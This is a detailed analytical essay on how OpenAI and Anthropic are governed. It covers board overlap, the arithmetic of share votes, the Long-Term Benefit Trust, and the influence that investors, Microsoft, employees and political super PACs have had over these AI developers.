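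Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation's finances could bias the committee towards speed. The Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* values the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, and the shares it already owned at $140.2 billion. The warrant pays out only if growth is very fast, so it rewards risk more than ordinary shares do. But the existing stake is worth about five times as much, so the Foundation would have a strong interest in the company's success even without the warrant. Trustees who want to spend more on curing diseases could sincerely believe that a quick release is the charitable choice.

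### Mostly the same people on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The Foundation has the power to appoint and remove the Group's directors, so its board members mostly hold that power over themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that the power is "effectively meaningless" if they are loyal mainly to the company.

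Directors who sit on both boards face no conflict of legal duties on safety and security, because the law requires them to consider only the mission in both roles. Their duties do conflict on other matters. As directors of OpenAI Group, they may approve a lucrative contract because it serves shareholders well and the mission tolerably. As directors of the Foundation, they should then consider whether to replace the people who approved it, including themselves.

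OpenAI's two boards share nearly all their directors. Some overlap is useful because directors who sit on both boards know the business, while a separate board of part-time trustees might learn of problems late and rely on whatever managers chose to tell it. But a few shared directors would be enough for that.

Both attorneys general asked that at least one more director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalization. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. In July it had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. Adding a second Foundation-only director would be a modest correction, because the people who sit on both boards could still outvote the two who do not.

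OpenAI Group's board must also have a majority of independent directors, meaning people outside management with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides who meets this test. Altman is the only manager on the board, so it easily meets the requirement if everyone outside management counts as independent. But Not For Private Gain found that a majority of the directors had business ties that could affect their judgment when profit and mission conflict. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer must give directors who serve on both boards yearly training on their separate duties.

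### When shareholders can remove a director

Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain describes the rule, citing the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own board can also remove directors without a shareholder vote.

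Suppose investors want to remove a director who they think delays too many products, and the Foundation objects. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation owns a fraction *f* of the shares, the investors need two-thirds of all votes, which is (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of the votes the Foundation does not hold. In October 2025 the Foundation had 26%, so they would have needed 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90%.

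They could not have done it without Microsoft, which held about 27%, because the other investors and employees together held only about 47%, short of the required two thirds. Even with Microsoft, they would have needed the holders of about 84% of that remaining stake to agree.

OpenAI has sold more shares since then. Particle News' *Leaked OpenAI cap table shows Microsoft's 17x gain* describes an unofficial ownership table that circulated in April 2026, after a $122 billion funding round. The last column below estimates ownership after the round that began to close in November. The estimate assumes OpenAI sells $20 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft buys any.

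| | October 2025 | April 2026 | After the November 2026 round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| All others | 47% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| Share of non-Foundation votes needed to remove a director | 90.1% | 89.8% | 89.4% |

The dilution has barely changed the result. The Foundation holds 25.8% and can block a removal if holders of another 7.6% vote with it. The April table also gives the Japanese investor SoftBank 11.7%, so investors would need both Microsoft and SoftBank to remove a director. They could succeed without Microsoft only if new share sales cut its stake and the Foundation's by more than a third, and one listing is unlikely to dilute them that much. Anthropic's record share sale in November added only about 7% to its share count.

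These sums assume that each holder's share of the votes equals its share of ownership, which is only roughly right. OpenAI says all its equity holders own the same type of stock, but *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that its certificate authorises both common shares and several series of preferred shares. In a joint statement quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*, the companies also gave Microsoft's 27% "on an as-converted diluted basis". Such a figure counts convertible shares as if their owners had already converted them, and usually includes shares the company has promised to employees but not yet issued.

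Promised shares cannot vote, so the Foundation's share of the actual votes is probably somewhat above 26%. If more than about 22% of the diluted total carried no vote, the Foundation could block a removal alone. Counting only the votes cast would make removal easier, but if Microsoft abstained, all the other shareholders together would have 47 votes against the Foundation's 26, or 64%, just under the two thirds they need.

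If the investors did win, the Foundation would choose the replacement. On a board of nine, the investors could remove three directors in a year, but the Foundation could fill all three seats with people who hold the same views. The removal power therefore works mainly as a threat to individual directors, some of whom may want to avoid a campaign against them. It also gives Microsoft a veto over removals that the Foundation opposes. A controlling investor could do much more because it could decide who joins the board.

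### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic also separates ownership from the choice of directors, but it divides that choice between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company set up the Trust because the public cannot hold the directors of a public benefit corporation to account. The Trust is to have five trustees with backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

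Anthropic (2026) had five classes of stock when it priced its shares for sale to the public on 18 November. Financial Express describes these classes based on the prospectus, the document in which a company sets out its finances and rules for new investors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
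| F | The founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Class N stock carries control at OpenAI but almost no votes at Anthropic. If a partner sells its Anthropic Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. However many Class A shares exist, the founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote.

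The Trust's majority is less secure than the table suggests. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the prospectus, explains how the seven seats work:

- the Trust elects three directors directly;
- shareholders elect another three, and the founders have most of those votes;
- the Trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

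The Trust can therefore fill three seats alone, and so can the founders. If the two sides disagree, the seventh director, whom both must approve, has the deciding vote. This requirement favours a compromise candidate. It also means the trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, cannot respond to a dispute by installing a board majority of their own choosing.

The trustees also cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. They would have to elect directors willing to do so. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the Trust cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of them. His point would apply to any body whose only power is to choose directors, but OpenAI's Foundation also has the SSC, which can halt a release.

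Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, but it belongs to the company's own board. Its members in November were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, but Anthropic's board has the usual PBC duty to balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. Anthropic does warn investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of that purpose.

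### How the Trust's powers can change

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised Anthropic, describes the original rules for amending the Trust's powers. The trustees could amend them by agreement with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend them without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against trustees who acted badly.

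*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized this last route, raising the possibility that shareholders could simply override the Trust. For shareholders, the failsafe was reassuring. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that it could not.

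Under the 2026 share structure, outside shareholders have only 49.9% of the general votes. If the 2023 rule still applies and counts those votes, they can no longer override the Trust unless the founders join them. With a two-thirds threshold, for example, the founders would need the support of a third of the other votes. The founders would therefore be a greater threat to the Trust than Amazon, Google or a pension fund if they fell out with the trustees and enough investors took their side.

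Anthropic has also planned for the end of the special shares. According to KSL's report on the prospectus, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. If the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the Trust would lose its majority, but the directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose. Those rules impose only a lenient balancing duty that few people can enforce.

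### Protection from investors can become power for founders

At Anthropic, much of the power to choose directors goes to the seven founders rather than to investors. According to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), the founders together own about 10% of the company but cast 50.1% of the general vote. They decide by majority how to cast those votes, so four of them can settle any ordinary shareholder question. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, also sits on the nominating committee. American stock exchanges normally require independent directors in that role, but Anthropic can use an exemption for companies with a controlling holder.

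Anthropic defends this arrangement in its prospectus, quoted by The Straits Times, by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together, have remained united since, and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Seven people with equal votes are also harder to capture or corrupt than one. SpaceX, by comparison, listed its shares in June with power concentrated in Elon Musk. But each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion on paper after Anthropic's listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so they have reason to care about the share price. They are also old colleagues, so they may share blind spots about the company.

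OpenAI's Class N stock can likewise protect either a charitable mission or an incumbent management, depending only on who holds it. Not For Private Gain notes that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, their appointment power would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report, published during Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI, that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Founders of ordinary companies often use such rights to entrench themselves.

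Investors sometimes push companies to take fewer risks. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's outside shareholders could bring a similar proposal to a vote, but the founders could defeat it even if every outside shareholder supported it.

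## How money and computing give backers influence

A backer who cannot choose OpenAI's directors can still stop paying, attach conditions to a payment, or negotiate a contract that also binds future directors. Employees who own shares can threaten to leave. All of these have happened at OpenAI since 2017, and several changed its structure.

### Musk's donations and the 2017 negotiations

OpenAI initially relied on donations. When it launched in 2015, it said that Elon Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion eventually. Musk testified that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Much of it came in quarterly payments, which had reached $5 million each by 2017.

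In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars of computing. That summer they and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company, according to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, but they could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. DW reports that Sam Altman testified that one of Musk's early suggestions was 90% of the equity. In one version of the plan, Musk would have named four of the twelve directors, and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever one each. Musk would not have named a majority of the board, but he would still have been a controlling investor because he would have held most of the shares. He told the jury that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as others invested.

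Brockman and Sutskever objected in an email that September that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). On 20 September, Musk told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

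Musk did stop his quarterly gifts, and according to OpenAI, another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered the gap. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk stopped in the middle of the talks, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), but Piedmont Exedra puts the end in 2018. Brockman testified that Musk meant to pressure the others into accepting his terms. In early October 2017, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, Musk's liaison to the organisation said he wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board as a sign of their commitment.

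Most of this account comes from people Musk was suing. He testified that the other founders had gone back on an agreement and wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. His email is consistent with both accounts. A donor can reasonably refuse to support a charity whose staff may be about to leave and found a start-up, but refusing also pressures them to give him what he wants.

The pressure did not win Musk control of OpenAI. The other founders rejected his terms, and he left the board in 2018. A donor has no claim on money he has already given, so his leverage comes from future donations, and he loses it once someone else offers to replace them. But OpenAI still needed billions of dollars, which would have to come from investors.

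### How the profit cap worked

The capped-profit company of 2019 offered investors a large but limited return. First-round investors could collect at most 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return no more than $1 billion.

| Total profits paid out | 1% of the total | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
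| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Until the company had paid out $100 billion, this investor had the same reasons as any shareholder to want more sales and quicker releases. After that, growth was worth nothing to the investor. The cap was therefore meant for an extreme outcome in which AGI earned more money than any company ever had, and did little to restrain investors before then. OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples.

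By December 2024 OpenAI was saying publicly that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman wrote that the profit cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He added that OpenAI now needed hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, which nobody had imagined at the start.

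Altman's argument about competition is weaker than it looks. If many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn profits above the cap, so investors should mind the cap less. They could still have disliked it because a capped claim is hard to value and hard to sell on a stock exchange, and because they could buy uncapped shares in a rival.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap, and the Foundation received its 26% stake. Let *C* be the most that all the capped investors and employees could collect, and *V* the total that OpenAI will ever pay out. Under the old terms the nonprofit would have received nothing until *V* passed *C*, and then *V* − *C*. Under the new terms it receives 0.26*V*, which is the larger amount if *V* is less than *C* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

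*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to about $100 billion in total. If there had been no other capped claims, the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit once OpenAI had paid out more than $135 billion. But later investors and employees also held capped claims, in amounts that OpenAI has not disclosed. This calculation also leaves out timing, later dilution and the Foundation's warrant.

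The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. His complaint is strongest if OpenAI becomes as profitable as AGI might make it, which is the case OpenAI designed the profit cap for. If OpenAI merely does well, the Foundation gains from the exchange, because it now shares in profits from the first dollar.

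### Money that depended on restructuring

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it become a for-profit business within two years. If it didn't, the investment would become debt, Engadget reports.

Shareholders are owed nothing if a company fails, but a lender can demand its money back and is paid before them if there is not enough for everyone. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, so it could hardly have repaid $6.6 billion without raising more, and new investors would probably have asked for the same restructuring. The October investors could therefore make it very expensive for OpenAI to refuse to restructure, without needing a seat on the board.

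SoftBank set a similar condition in 2025, when it led a funding round of up to $40 billion. It could reduce its own contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The press article *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion and that the restructuring also needed Microsoft's approval. OpenAI was therefore negotiating with Microsoft against a deadline, and Microsoft could ask for something in return for its consent.

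Altman and his colleagues, like the investors, wanted conventional shares. Since management welcomed the investors' condition, it put pressure mainly on those who might object, namely the nonprofit's directors and the two state attorneys general. If they refused, the company could lose funding.

The investors got ordinary shares without a cap, however, but not everything in the December 2024 plan, because the attorneys general insisted on nonprofit control. They invested anyway, which suggests that they cared much more about their returns than about who appointed the directors, or at least that they would not withdraw over it. Musk had made his money conditional in 2017 on a commitment to the nonprofit, but in 2024 investors with far more to offer made theirs conditional on a restructuring that loosened that commitment.

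### Microsoft's licence and its computers

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, in 2019, came with a commercial agreement. The agreement made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the only one OpenAI could run on, and made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Whatever its charter says, a company that trains its models on one supplier's machines cannot easily ignore that supplier.

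The agreement limited Microsoft's commercial rights to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. On paper, the exclusion protected the mission well, because the most powerful technology would stay with the nonprofit rather than go to its largest investor.

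The limit on Microsoft's rights depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that two companies with billions at stake could dispute for years. According to the report Willison quotes, an unpublished 2023 agreement instead said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the roughly $100 billion in profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. If so, Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI had systems capable of paying it in full, and a limit meant to protect humanity had come to depend largely on investors' returns.

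OpenAI and Microsoft have since revised the terms twice. OpenAI announced the first revision on the day of the recapitalization (OpenAI, 2025) and the second on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Azure only at first; later a right for Microsoft to be asked first | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft loses the right to be asked first; API products stay on Azure | Any cloud; products normally reach Azure first |
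| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, excluding AGI | To 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify it | No longer affects OpenAI's payments |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | A percentage, reportedly 20% | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a total cap |

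Microsoft gave up exclusivity but is now assured of its licence until 2032, however capable OpenAI's models become. OpenAI said in October 2025 that "appropriate safety guardrails" would apply to models after AGI, but did not say what they were. The October terms also gave Microsoft rights, until 2030 at the latest, to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models meant only for internal use, so Microsoft could still have rights to a model that OpenAI decided not to release.

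According to the October announcement, OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models" if they met certain capability criteria. The word "now" implies that Microsoft's contract had previously restricted such releases. OpenAI had published the weights of two language models that August, so either the restriction was not absolute or Microsoft had waived it. Still, a donor who read OpenAI's founding promises of openness would not have guessed that an investor's contract might affect whether OpenAI could keep them.

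OpenAI reduced Microsoft's influence by finding other suppliers. It joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme. Amazon then said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April terms let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider.

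Microsoft now also depends on OpenAI, and cutting off such a large customer would hurt it badly. Its revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the end of that quarter, OpenAI had yet to pay $7.2 billion that Microsoft had already billed or earned.

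So no single supplier can dictate to OpenAI as easily as Microsoft could have in 2020, but OpenAI's commitments to pay for computing still put pressure on its board. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it plans to triple its revenue. A board that held back a major model for six months would lose the sales and still owe for the computers. Investors would not need to intervene, because the directors would already know the cost. This pressure is probably stronger than any right Microsoft has ever held, and changing the voting rules would not relieve it.

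### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

The nonprofit's board used its strongest power on Friday 17 November 2023, in the clearest test of formal power against money. Four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Another Microsoft executive promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and Altman came back. On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive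 of the software company Salesforce. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

Many employees had money at stake that week. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

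On one reading, the directors lost because of money. Staff had both a reason to want Altman back and somewhere else to go, so the directors' decision failed without being overturned in court. Employees who sided with the board risked the value of their shares. Microsoft could credibly offer those who sided with Altman jobs at the same pay because it already had a licence to OpenAI's models and the computers to run them on. Such choices make it hard for a charity's board to govern its staff.

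On the other reading, the directors were to blame. They gave their staff and investors almost no explanation, even in private. Their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon sided with Altman, and they had to replace her within two days. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That may be a defensible view of a charity's purpose, but it was a poor way to reassure employees. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter against the board three days later. He has since testified that the directors rushed because they were inexperienced.

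The share sale alone cannot explain why more than nine in ten employees signed. Some were loyal to Altman, some were angry at the board's silence, and some must have found it hard to refuse when everyone around them was signing. The board might have kept a good part of the staff if it had offered documents, examples and a successor who wanted the job. Its complaint about Altman's candour was not obviously baseless, since witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit also described him as dishonest, though Fortune (2026) reports that he denied this.

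But the directors' mistakes mattered so much because of the money. A board can usually survive a badly explained dismissal if most employees keep working while it finds a better explanation. OpenAI's directors had only a weekend to find one. Their conduct probably explains why they lost so quickly and completely, but they had no room for error because of the shares, the licence and Microsoft's offer. A more careful board would have had a better chance, but it would still have had to persuade hundreds of people to risk a large sum for a decision they had no part in.

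### The Foundation's wealth and its directors' investments

The nonprofit has its own financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Bret Taylor (2025) presents this as a strength in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more money the nonprofit will have for its charitable work.

The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent very little of its holding. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit company began, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and, EconoTimes reports, about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.6% of its holding. It has also committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health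 and to making society more resilient to AI.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, cautions against judging the nonprofit by its grants. What the company builds, he argues, matters as much to the mission as where the money goes. He is right, and that is why the size of the Foundation's holding is a problem. An ordinary grant-maker could simply want its shares to rise, but the Foundation is also supposed to stop the company from doing profitable things that are bad for humanity.

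To keep its $25 billion promise, the Foundation will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them, because a company that burns $45 billion in cash a year is unlikely to pay dividends. The promise equals about 18% of the value of the Foundation's shares at the end of 2025, and that percentage would rise if the share price fell.

The warrant adds to this, though perhaps less than its terms suggest. It depends on the share price when it expires in 2040, so a brief peak before then does not count. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price then exceeds the tenfold target. The share price also rises more slowly than the company's total value, because part of any increase in value comes from selling new shares.

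A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, and by late 2026 it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Microsoft's stake fell from 27% to 24% over roughly the same period. If that was only because OpenAI issued new shares, it now has about an eighth more shares. At the valuation it is seeking, each share would be worth about 2.2 times as much as in October 2025, and would then need to grow by 11% a year to reach the target. That is still fast for a company this large, but it does not require a reckless gamble now. The incentive to gamble could become stronger in the late 2030s if the share price is just short of the target.

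Some directors also have money of their own in companies that do business with OpenAI. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) draws on evidence from Musk's lawsuit for its list:

- Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the California memorandum.
- Altman's stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity, is worth about $1.7 billion.
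- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman's stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to look into his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

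*OpenAI Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but the stakes alone don't prove that. Cerebras may have offered the best chips for the price, and a director with a conflict can leave the room while the others decide. But OpenAI's spending on computing and power makes it heavily dependent on outside money. Directors who own part of the suppliers gain from that spending even if OpenAI never makes a profit, so they may be slower to ask whether OpenAI needs to spend so much.

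Recusal also works best when enough people without a conflict remain. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's other nine directors still sit on both boards.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO*. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) reports that Altman refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as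 Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the new target. OpenAI had meanwhile cut its private fundraising goal from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange would make its backers' influence easier to see. The company would have to publish audited accounts, describe its most important contracts, and disclose large transactions with companies in which its directors have an interest. Much of what outsiders know about Microsoft's terms and Altman's investments comes from leaks, Microsoft's accounts and a lawsuit. Regular disclosure would help the attorneys general as well as investors.

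A listing would also weaken investors' power to attach conditions to their money. A listed company can sell shares to thousands of buyers, none of whom is likely to be able to demand a new legal structure in return. Once the initial restrictions expired, employees could sell their shares on any trading day, so they would no longer depend on company-arranged sales, which a boardroom crisis can cancel. In a repeat of November 2023, though, the share price would fall publicly within minutes, and employees and pension funds would both lose money.

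New shares would also dilute Microsoft and the Foundation further, but probably not enough for the other shareholders to remove a director without Microsoft's votes.

Some backers badly want OpenAI's stock market listing to happen. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI was due to reach about $65 billion by October 2026, and SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day on the news that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list. Altman told employees that if AI begins to improve itself, the results could be hard to foresee and OpenAI might do better to stay private during that period, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He added that the enormous cost of computing might bring the listing forward instead.

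## How backers use political influence

Backers can also try to influence the laws that developers must obey. A law applies to every developer regardless of its charter, so an investor may gain more from blocking a law than from holding a board seat. In the United States, most rules for advanced AI come from states such as California and New York. Since 2025, the main fight has been over federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state laws.

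### Campaign money

Leading the Future is the best-funded committee on the industry's side. As a super PAC, it may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It launched in August 2025 to support candidates who want a single, light national standard. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses federal filings, puts its receipts at $75.5 million by the end of March. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four people supplied more than 99% of that total. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that receipts had reached only $75.8 million by the end of June.

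The backers argue publicly that America could lose its lead in AI, and with it economic strength and national security, as an a16z executive quoted by Fortune (2025) put it. The number of state bills gives the argument some force. A trade group counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But the number of bills is a reason to have one set of rules, and a strict national law would provide that as well as a light one. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) notes that a16z also has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. The same article describes the super PAC's plan to advertise on subjects like immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI.

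The committee's best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Bores lost, although his side spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, whose figures are slightly higher, reports $15 million spent for him and $8 million against.

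In the November elections, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The group also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Still, a group that wants to stop legislation needs fewer legislators on its side than one that wants to pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

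OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company had given nothing to super PACs, that Brockman's gift was personal, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the committee, which OpenAI confirms. The director of Build American AI, a nonprofit in the same network, also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid anything. The funding claim rests on the director's account, and outsiders cannot check it because Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

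OpenAI's staff influenced Greg Brockman more than any founding document did. Seven of them gave over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival of the committee Leading the Future. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give it another $25 million in 2026, but in June Greg Brockman told colleagues that he had no plans to and felt terrible about the distraction (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

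Meta spends its own money and concentrates on state politics. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports that the company put $45 million into a committee that can operate in several states and $20 million into one for California. Two other committees, one for each party, backed candidates in states including Texas, where Meta is building three data centres. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that the committees had returned $25 million of the $65 million by mid-October.

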